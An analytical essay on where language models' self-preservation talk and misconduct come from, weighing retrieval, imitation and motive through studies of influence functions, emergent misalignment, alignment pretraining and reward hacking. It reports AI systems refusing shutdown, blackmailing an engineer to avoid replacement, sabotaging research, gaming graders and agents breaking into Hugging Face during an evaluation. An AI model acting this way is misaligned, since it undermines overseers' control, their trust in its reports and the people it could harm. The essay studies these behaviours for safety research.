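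They reject the idea that the model stitches together sentences from its training text, because they found no nearly identical sentences there, even with the keyword filter. They conclude that the model imitates at a high level of abstraction, drawing on stories about such characters and explicit descriptions of their behavior.

Grosse and colleagues argue more tentatively against planning. An agent that plans may adopt instrumental subgoals, which are steps that help with almost any aim, such as avoiding a shutdown. If the assistant's answers had come from this kind of planning, they would expect texts about complex plans to rank highly for influence, and they saw none. But they add that a model could have learned to plan from many texts, each with too little influence to rank highly. They therefore call their results weak evidence against planning, and prefer imitation because it is a simpler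 explanation of the answers.

How weak the evidence is depends on how likely planning texts would be to appear if the model did plan:

odds of planning after the search = odds before × P(no planning texts found | planning) / P(no planning texts found | imitation)

If such texts would rank highly one time in five when the model planned, and never when it imitated, finding none multiplies the odds that it planned by only 0.8. Nobody knows the true rate, but it may well be low, because the scores can miss skills the model had already learned well and they treat the attention parts of the network as fixed.

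The argument from simplicity is stronger, at least for these three answers. Each is a few sentences that anyone familiar with science fiction could write without sharing the character's aims. The paperclips prompt even assigns the role. But the argument does not extend to everything a model does, because a model that imitates in these answers could still plan during a long task.

The lists also do not cleanly separate imitation from planning. When Ruis and colleagues found the slope formula in influential passages, they took it as evidence that the model had learned a procedure. One of the top five texts for the paperclips query also contains something like a procedure. It explains, using paperclips as an example, that an AI with almost any goal has an incentive to build up its capacity and gain an advantage over anything that could stop it. Grosse and colleagues treat such a text as a description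 to imitate. But a model could learn from it either how to write in the voice of such an agent or how to pursue a goal, and the influence score would not distinguish between the two.

### Three readings of the Hal scene

People who accept the result about Hal disagree about what it means. Shalizi shows it on a slide headed "GenAI is information retrieval" and names the novel it comes from. In DeLong's repost of the talk, the slide also includes the claim that, with the right tools and access, "we can quantify the influence of each training document on every response".

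That is roughly true in principle, but it would be true of almost any model fitted to data. Suppose a statistician fits a straight line to 100 points. The line's prediction at any position is a weighted sum of the 100 observed values:

prediction = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + w₁₀₀y₁₀₀

The weights give the exact contribution of every point to every prediction, yet the line consists of only two numbers, a slope and an intercept, and usually returns values that none of the points had. Measurable influence is therefore no evidence that a system stores its data and looks it up. Shalizi's broader claim, that models work by formula, fits the Hal result better. The computer that does not want to be left alone or switched off is a stock character, and the assistant could have written a new answer based on it.

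Grosse and colleagues' own reading, abstract imitation, differs from Shalizi's mainly in name, since both involve a learned type of character and neither requires a copied sentence. The name still affects what people expect, because "retrieval" suggests that the answer belongs to Clarke's novel, while "imitation" suggests that the model could behave similarly in situations Clarke never described.

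Grosse and colleagues call the desert scene a striking example of abstract generalization, because the assistant's objection to a shutdown seems to draw on a human's instinct for survival. Perhaps the model has an internal representation of wanting to survive that applies equally to people, computers and aliens. But representing a desire is different from having it. A novelist can understand the fear of death well enough to write the desert scene without being afraid herself.

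One scene is weak evidence for such a representation. The man also wonders whose voice he has heard, and the passage's score may come from that or from its style rather than from the danger. The ranking is also uncertain, because shutdown is one of the three queries for which a longer search would probably have found much higher scores.

Researchers could separate the three readings by editing the passages and calculating new scores. Grosse and colleagues point out that such tests take little computation with EK-FAC, and they did this for word order with their invented president of Astrobia. The readings predict different results:

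| Test | Retrieval of particular text | Abstract imitation of AI characters | General representation of wanting to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retell the Hal scene in other words | Score falls sharply | Little change | Little change |
| Make Hal a human crew member | Little change | Score falls | Little change |
| Give the man in the desert plenty of water | Little change | Little change | Score falls |
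| Compare the refusal with an equally long answer that consents | Texts that share the refusal's wording still rank highly | Stories about machines that resist people still rank highly | Stories about anyone trying to stay alive still rank highly |

The last test would probably be the most useful, because the comparison cancels out the tone, length and subject that the two answers share. But even a clear result in favour of a general representation would be evidence only about what the model writes. To learn whether the representation affects behaviour, researchers would have to find it in the model's internal activity, strengthen or weaken it, and check whether this changes what the model does as well as what it says.

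### Why the assistant gave these answers

Grosse and colleagues are unsure how far their conclusions apply to the larger model behind the assistant. At most, the scores explain how these answers entered its "initial repertoire" for fine-tuning, not why the finished assistant gave them. The scoring would also have produced a list of influential texts if the assistant had consented to the shutdown.

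In another of their queries, an assistant rejects a proposal to accept slightly harmful answers in exchange for more helpful ones, and says that no AI system should make such a deal. Crowdworkers read six influential texts for this answer in the largest model, and three were about the design or risks of AI. Articles of the same kind thus made an assistant more likely both to insist on safety and to claim to seek power, so knowing that a model was trained on many warnings about AI does not tell us which it will do.

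Small changes in the question may also change the answer. In another query, a user asks, "What is your objective function?", and the assistant answers that it has no goals beyond serving humans. The nearly identical question "What are your goals?" led to the speech about power. The two answers may come from different versions of the assistant. If a single version gave both, at least one was not an accurate report of a stable motive.

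Researchers would have to trace the effects of fine-tuning to explain the assistant's choice, and Grosse and colleagues expect this to be harder. Many different parameter values fit a small fine-tuning dataset equally well. The values that fine-tuning reaches depend on everything the model learned in pretraining, and the influence formula does not capture this dependence.

### Harmful traits in fine-tuned models

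Later researchers have nevertheless traced harmful traits to fine-tuning data. Most of them study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues fine-tuned the open model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe career advice. They then asked it 44 questions, ten times each, about everyday relationships, safety, and its persona and worldview. Another language model judged about 45% of the answers to be misaligned.

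To find the examples responsible, they contrasted better and worse answers to the same question, which removed much of what the answers had in common. They then deleted a fifth of the training examples in various ways and retrained the model 12 times for each:

| Examples deleted | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None, or a random fifth | About 45% |
| The fifth with the highest influence scores | About 40% |
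| The fifth with the lowest influence scores | Almost 55% |
| The fifth that a safety classifier rated most harmful | No significant change |
| The fifth that the classifier rated least harmful | About 47% |

The scores therefore reflected more than how harmful the text was. Kowal and colleagues likewise found that examples in the same category of bad data differed in how strongly they produced traits such as evil and sycophancy. Paulo and colleagues found larger differences when they trained on only a tenth of the data. The most influential tenth produced about 20 percentage points more misaligned answers than a random tenth, and the least influential tenth produced about 20 points fewer.

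Part of this difference may reflect how well the model learned to give bad career advice. When Paulo and colleagues trained only on the least influential fifth of the examples, the share of bad answers to career questions also fell, from about 95% to just under 80%. They do not explain what makes an example influential, and neither its length nor the model's loss on it predicted its influence well. The most influential examples also differed between models, so influence depends on the model as well as the text.

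Scores based on one type of question worked reasonably well for the others. This suggests that bad career advice changed something in the model that also affects its answers about its worldview. Paulo and colleagues describe a possible explanation from earlier work, in which fine-tuning strengthens an "evil" persona that the model learned in pretraining. That persona would be a harmful counterpart to the general representation that the desert scene suggests.

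*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) provides evidence against a single persona of this kind. The researchers trained one version of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct on insecure code and another on bad medical advice. In each, they identified a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to misaligned answers. Removing the medical model's own direction made it less misaligned, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model made it significantly more misaligned. Rewriting requests for advice in the training data as coding tasks, or the reverse, significantly lowered misalignment even though the content stayed the same. What these models learned evidently depended on the kind of data and its format, which fits a collection of narrower patterns better than one general persona. The experiment did not examine talk of survival, which might work differently.

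None of these researchers traced a fine-tuned assistant's refusal to be shut down to individual training examples. In the nearest work, *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) chose eight behaviours, including resistance to shutdown, and used software to search for fine-tuning data that produced them. The data had to look ordinary and give readers little hint of the effect. The software tested each dataset of about 150 prompts and responses by fine-tuning a 1.7-billion-parameter model on it. The search found 6,575 suitable datasets across the eight behaviours, and many of them also worked on larger models or models from other developers.

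In 63% of trials on a sample of 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers correctly predicted a behaviour that the data would produce. Guessing would have scored 50%, and a leading language model scored 86%. Searching an assistant's fine-tuning data for a scene like Hal's might therefore fail to reveal the source of its survival talk, even if the data had caused it. In a similar case cited by Ye and colleagues, Anthropic reported that a business-skills dataset used to train Claude Opus 4.7 had accidentally made the model more dishonest, which the company discovered only after release.

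Their collection does not show how often ordinary fine-tuning has such effects, because the software searched for datasets that had them. The effects could also be small, since a dataset qualified if the behaviour exceeded the original model's normal range and appeared in at least three test answers. Because the tests scored written responses, a model that "resists shutdown" in this collection may only have written a refusal, like the assistant that refused its consent.

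## What the sources of behaviour predict about motives

Many people would dismiss such refusals by arguing that language models are retrieval engines and retrieval engines have no motives, so language models have none. If the argument is sound, nobody needs to ask whether an assistant would act on what it says about survival.

### Two premises and an ambiguous term

The conclusion follows only if "retrieval engine" means the same thing in both premises. The first premise is most convincing if the term means verbatim retrieval, but then the second premise is false. Taking the term to mean retrieval of patterns makes the second premise much more plausible, but the first then needs a separate argument.

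The first premise can fail even for exact lookup. Chess programmers have built endgame tablebases, which list the best move for every position with only a few pieces on the board. A program that plays from such a table just looks up each move. With a king and rook against a lone king, it forces checkmate in at most 16 moves from any winning position. It does this whatever the opponent plays, so its disposition to bring about checkmate persists when circumstances change, as a motive must. The disposition is very narrow, since the program could not make a single move on a board of a different size. Some people reasonably reserve the word "motive" for beings that feel something, but in that sense the argument no longer predicts what a model will do.

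Developers turn a language model into an agent by running it in a loop. The model writes a command, other software runs it and adds the result to the prompt, and the model writes the next command. Suppose the model has learned a pattern in which a computer resists being replaced. At each step, this pattern makes the model more likely to write commands that hinder the replacement. If a command fails, the failure becomes part of the prompt, and characters who want something usually respond to failure by trying another way. The learned pattern alone can therefore lead the agent to get around obstacles.

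The argument also assumes that the origin of a disposition settles how it works now. A girl may decide to become a doctor because her older sister wants to be one. If she is still working night shifts 20 years later, her ambition is real even though it began as imitation. Grosse and colleagues' finding that an assistant's refusal imitates fictional computers is likewise about the refusal's origin. An origin can still suggest limits worth testing. If the girl copied only what her sister said at dinner, she will probably give up at the first chemistry exam. Similarly, a model that has learned only how threatened computers speak may do nothing when it has the chance to act.

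### What the retrieval side can reply

In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in what it describes as a controlled simulation with fictional people. According to Fortune (2025), the model received information that another AI system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. The testers left it only two real options, accepting the replacement or attempting blackmail. In most of these scenarios, it threatened to reveal the affair.

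The Next Web (2026) interprets this test in a way that fits the retrieval picture. On this reading, the model had learned a pattern from stories about cornered AIs, the test matched that pattern, and the model produced the text that comes next in such stories. This explains the blackmail without the more mysterious idea that the model really has goals.

A defender of the retrieval picture might argue that the agent's apparent persistence comes from the prompt. The messages about the replacement and the affair stay there at every step, so the model keeps continuing the same story. It is only weak evidence for this view that the same model has nothing to protect in a new conversation about recipes, since people don't act on most of their motives while cooking either. The point about the prompt is a more serious objection, because a disposition that needs one kind of scene to set it off may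 not persist through enough changes to count as a motive. A prediction also follows from the retrieval picture's claim about what language models are, which is that the resistance should disappear when the scene stops resembling the stories.

### Individuals, actors and authors

People who reject the comparison with a search engine usually compare the model with a person instead. What they should expect from the model depends on which person they choose.

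*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage research in a simulation when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was named Claude. The rate was still quite high under its own name. If a model carried one set of aims from scene to scene, as an individual does, changing the AI's name would not affect its conduct.

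An actor's behaviour depends on the role, so a change of name could easily change it. But an actor also has aims outside the role that limit the performance, so someone who plays Othello every night does not hurt the actress who plays Desdemona. If models were like actors, their behaviour in a test would be a poor guide to their behaviour when the stakes were real, and researchers would need to know whether a model could distinguish the two situations.

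An author can describe what characters with opposite aims would do without sharing any of those aims. Kutasov and colleagues found something a little like this after training models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. The models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. The researchers take this to mean that the model does not fully identify with the Claude character. The comparison with an author also suggests that a model could convincingly portray how a character would act in a situation no earlier writer had described.

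A retrieval engine's behaviour would depend only on how closely the scene resembled stored scenes. Changing a name would also change its behaviour if the new name appeared in different kinds of text. The name test is therefore evidence against the individual but does not distinguish between the other three. Tests in new situations should distinguish the author from a retrieval engine that returns near-copies, but not from one that returns general patterns. They would leave open whether anything underlying the characters stays constant, as an actor's or author's own aims do. Even a forecaster who expects nothing constant has to predict which character will appear, and that character's aims will matter for as long as it stays.

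### Four changes to the replacement test

The three versions of the retrieval picture make different predictions about an agent that learns it will be replaced. On the verbatim version, the agent could resist only by reproducing a stored passage. The blackmail counts against this version, because no stored passage could have contained the names of the people invented for the test.

On the fuzzy version, the agent resists because the scene resembles one in its training text. Resistance should weaken as the wording moves away from that text, just as paraphrases contributed much less to memorization than near-copies did in Shilov and colleagues' experiments. Translating the scene should weaken resistance even more, because it changes nearly all the words. In an unfamiliar setting, the agent should behave like the character in the nearest text, who may have no interest in surviving.

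On the pattern version, resistance depends on whether the model recognizes an AI facing replacement. Wording and language should make little difference, at least in large models, and the setting can be new. Removing all stories about AIs facing replacement from training should greatly weaken the resistance, but some might remain, because many texts describe people who cling to their lives or jobs.

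| Change to the test | Verbatim version | Fuzzy version | Pattern version | Stable motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the prompt | No resistance | Weaker with each change | Little change | Little change |
| Translate the prompt | No resistance | Much weaker | Little change | Little change |
| Use a setting no text describes | No resistance | Conduct from the nearest text, whatever it is | Resistance if the scene is recognizable | Resistance if the agent can work out the threat |
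| Remove the relevant stories and retrain | No resistance | None, if near-copies go too | Much weaker, perhaps not gone | Depends on where the motive came from |

The last two columns are nearly the same, so someone who accepts the pattern version has no reason to expect safer conduct than someone who thinks the model has a motive. Unlike the other rows, the bottom row tests only where the resistance came from. If the resistance disappears after retraining without the stories, the stories were its source, but that result does not show how the resistance worked in the model trained on them.

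A better test of whether an agent has a motive or is repeating a pattern from its training data would make the threat less obvious. The agent might have to infer from an entry in a maintenance schedule that its server will be wiped. It could prevent this with a routine action, such as correcting a date, so that neither the scene nor the action resembled a story. If the agent still acted, its behaviour would be harder to explain by its training data.

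One detail of the original test suggests that the model has a goal, though it also fits a learned pattern. Fortune quotes Anthropic's safety report for Claude Opus 4, which states that the model "generally prefers advancing its self-preservation via ethical means" and sometimes takes extremely harmful actions when no ethical means are available. We would expect a model with a goal to choose its means to suit the circumstances. But many fictional characters also plead before they threaten, and the model could have learned the pattern from them.

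In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found that newer models from several developers sometimes act against their instructions in simulated settings quite unlike a shutdown story. However, the researchers had searched for such failures.

### Pretraining with more or less text about AI

The experiment closest to the removal test is in *Alignment Pretraining*. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, changing only the text about AI. For one model, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with text containing negative mentions of intelligent non-human characters such as Hal, which removed 9.3% of the main pretraining text. They trained two other models on all of the ordinary text plus documents written by language models, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's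 added documents showed AI systems in high-stakes situations choosing a harmful action, such as deceiving their developers, while the other's showed them choosing the responsible action.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. The misaligned action always offered something useful for many goals, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. Articles and similar sources supplied 2,671 of the scenarios, and the additional documents described AIs in similar situations, with about 2,800 documents per scenario in each set. The other 1,503 scenarios came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents for them.

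| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affects these choices, but the two sets of additional documents support different versions of the retrieval picture. The documents about misaligned AI had an effect only when they described similar scenarios, as the fuzzy version predicts. The documents about aligned AI worked almost as well without describing similar scenarios, which fits the prediction of the pattern version. Perhaps they taught a simple rule, that an AI takes the responsible-sounding option, which a model can apply without any similar example.

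A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% is closer to indifference than to a preference for power. The filtered model had learned little about AI in such situations and may have guessed in many of them, so its 31% need not reflect a drive that survived the removal of the stories. Tice and colleagues measured choices between written options in English, with one training run for each model. Their results show that pretraining text can change what a model expects an AI to do, but they did not test what a model does as an agent.

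Some of the effect survived fine-tuning. All the models received the same training on conversations and preferred answers. When a prompt then asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained with documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained with documents about misaligned AI had chosen the misaligned action more often than the ordinary model before fine-tuning, but did so less often afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. When they added the documents about misaligned AI only late in training, the increase in misaligned choices survived fine-tuning.

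### Documents that describe reward hacking

Tice and colleagues' documents describe AIs making choices, so a model could imitate the examples. Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tried to rule this out in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that violates the intent of the request. They used a language model to write two sets of documents that discuss Claude's tendencies without demonstrating them. One set describes an invented world where Claude is driven to maximize reward and often hacks, and the other describes a world where it always tries to do what the user wants. They trained pretrained models on one of the two sets, then gave them tasks with files to process and incentives to cheat.

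In the largest model of the main series, the documents about a hacking Claude raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the documents about a faithful Claude lowered it to 3.5%. The share of the model's private notes that reasoned about getting reward rose more, from 0.5% to 7.3%, after the documents about a hacking Claude, and larger models showed larger increases.

The verbatim and fuzzy versions don't easily explain this result, because the models were given a description of the conduct and produced the conduct itself. The pattern version explains it better, but it needs an unusual kind of pattern, a statement about a character that the model then applies to its own output. The effects were also small and took a lot of text, between 92 and 150 million tokens. One of the larger models did not hack more after training on text that said Claude hacks. Hu and colleagues present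 the work as preliminary.

More realistic fine-tuning removed nearly all of the worst effects, such as deception and attempts to overwrite the tests that grade a program. In a further experiment, the researchers took models whose reward seeking was very low after fine-tuning and trained them on a toy task that rewarded hacking. The models that had earlier been trained on documents about a hacking Claude ended up reasoning about reward substantially more than the others, so the documents had a lasting effect that ordinary tests did not show before this later training.

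### Anthropic's account of the blackmail

In a public statement quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic wrote that it believes the blackmail originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and wanting to preserve itself. The company's later training at the time made this neither worse nor better. Kutasov and colleagues report that nearly all of Claude 4's training in good conduct consisted of ordinary conversations, without the tools an agent uses. They think that when the test put the model in a situation this training had not covered, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in such stories.

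To test this account, Anthropic trained a model on documents about Claude's principles and on invented stories in which AIs behave well, none of them about blackmail. The best mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, so changing what the model had learned about AI characters changed its conduct as an agent. This does not show that evil-AI fiction had caused the blackmail, just as aspirin relieving a headache does not show that a lack of aspirin caused it. To show that, Anthropic would have to remove the fiction and pretrain again. Tice and colleagues' filtered model comes closest to such a test, but it was far too weak to work as an agent.

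A different experiment by Kutasov and colleagues is more informative about the fuzzy version. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios very similar to their tests, in which the assistant always declined to do harm. If the model acts on its nearest stored text, this should have worked extremely well, but the average rate of harmful conduct on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more such examples it fell to about 1%.

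Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advises a user about the user's own ethical problem, produced the same 1% rate. These conversations looked quite different from the tests, and the AI in them had nothing at stake. The quality of the advice mattered most. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to follow its principles more closely, the rate was 19%. Similarity to the test evidently mattered less than what the model learned from the examples about the character and its reasons.

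The model's reasoning in the blackmail test can support either side. Kutasov and colleagues give an example in which the model writes that its primary goal is to serve American interests, that it could not do so after being decommissioned, and that it must therefore prevent the decommissioning. This has the form of an instrumental subgoal, but it also resembles how a calculating computer would talk in a film. The written explanation also may not reflect what produced the action.

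### Villains and bad advice

The experiments so far changed the text about AI that models were given. Emergent misalignment begins with narrow bad examples that need not mention AI. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) credits the discovery to Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and got malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, produced the same effect with bad advice in several fields, including law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained to give bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank.

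No source in the fine-tuning data resembles that answer. To find out what had changed, the researchers broke the model's internal activity into 2.1 million features and looked for those that had become more active. Ten had a strong effect on misalignment, and the most powerful corresponded to a toxic character. Strengthening that feature made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Fine-tuning had apparently strengthened a character that the model had already learned.

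Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, asked what kind of text such characters come from. They found similar features in four open models. Strengthening just one made Gemma 3 27B give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% after the most effective fine-tuning. They then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features. Many were about villains, manipulation and domination, often from fan pages about fictional characters, while others shared only a mocking tone. The link between the documents and the features is a correlation, and the developers have not published the models' training text, so the documents show only what kind of text might have formed the features.

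Fine-tuning on 1,000 of the documents about villains, cleaned up and given suitable prompts, produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and almost a third of the answers in that case were incoherent. Fine-tuning on new questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same documents raised the rate to as much as 10.4%, with fewer than a tenth of answers incoherent. When the questions and answers were based on randomly chosen documents, the rate was 4.0%. The text about villains therefore contributed to the misalignment, but only when it was rewritten as an assistant answering a user, or perhaps only when a language model had phrased it.

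Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning connects an existing character to the role of assistant rather than creating a new one. If so, listing the villains in a model's training text will not reveal how the assistant behaves, because almost every model's training text contains villains. The connection between a character and the assistant's role matters more. The documents Tice and colleagues used were already about AI systems, which may be why they changed an AI assistant's choices so easily.

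There is some evidence that the outcome of narrow fine-tuning depends on what the model was like beforehand. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. The changes are also easy to reverse. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment. A disposition can therefore appear in conversations about both money and politics and still be suppressed by a small amount of training. It resembles a motive because it appears across such different circumstances, regardless of how easily training suppresses it.

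### Aims that come from reward

One would expect a model that had learned about AI from fiction to seek survival and power. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less by stealing the answers. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They had six days at OpenAI, and their wording is cautious.

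The aim of finding out how one will be graded has some textual sources, although no famous story is about a machine with that aim. AI researchers write a great deal about reward hacking, and students everywhere want to know what will be on the exam. Hu and colleagues showed that training a model on text about reward hacking can encourage it. Still, the aim may come from reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and a grader scores its attempts, because it is close to what developers reward there.

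In its simplest form, this training changes the parameters θ after each attempt in proportion to

(score − average score) × ∇ log P(attempt)

Attempts that score above average become more probable, and the others less so. The model wrote the attempts itself, so the text that teaches it appears in no collection of web pages. Many developers also penalize the model for moving far from its starting point. With that penalty, the ideal result is

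P(attempt after training) ∝ P(attempt before) × e^(score/β)

where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. Suppose that a model cheats in one attempt in 1,000, that cheating scores 1 and that every honest attempt fails and scores 0. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of cheating by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the share of attempts that cheat rises from 0.1% to about 96%.

Attribution to pretraining text could explain at most the original 0.1% cheating rate. It might identify a forum post about cheating with an influence score of 0.1, meaning that another copy would have raised the rate to about 0.11%. The factor of 22,000 came from the grader, so searching the pretraining text won't reveal it. A list of influential texts would look much the same whether the finished model cheated once in 1,000 attempts or almost every time.

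The formula also shows why pretraining still matters, since an attempt the model never makes cannot earn a reward. This fits Hu and colleagues' toy experiment, in which their documents made later reward seeking more common, and a result from Wang and colleagues. They trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers in fields such as health and car maintenance. The models became broadly misaligned even though the grader gave them only a score and no malicious text to copy. Some of their written reasoning mentioned a "bad boy" persona. Versions without safety training became substantially more misaligned than versions with it, whereas safety training had made little difference when the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on written examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more when it learns from its own attempts.

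Reinforcement learning seems likely to produce something closer to a motive than pretraining does. Pretraining text contains characters with many different aims, and a model predicts the text best by following the aims of whichever character is present. In reinforcement learning, a grader that scores results gives high scores to the same kind of outcome in every task, however the task is worded. If the tasks vary enough, a disposition to bring about that outcome may be a simpler way to score well on all of them than a separate habit for each kind of task. Kutasov and colleagues found something like these separate habits after another kind of training. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had practised on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, almost never attempted blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than later Claude models in unfamiliar situations.

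Researchers could try applying influence functions to the attempts, treating each one as a training text. But the formula assumes a fixed list of texts, where removing one leaves the others unchanged. In reinforcement learning, removing an early attempt changes the model that writes all the later ones. Comparing copies of the model saved before and after a stretch of training may be more practical. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether the misbehaviour goes back to specific reinforcement learning runs.

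Kutasov and colleagues made such a comparison for blackmail and similar conduct. They measured four versions of a small Claude model during reinforcement learning, and all became better aligned, including the one without any special preparation. They use this as part of their argument that the blackmail came from pretraining. But they used only tasks designed to teach harmlessness, so we can infer little from the result about training that rewards a model for passing software tests or breaking into systems. They say their methods would not reduce the risk of a model learning to hack its rewards in tasks that encourage it.
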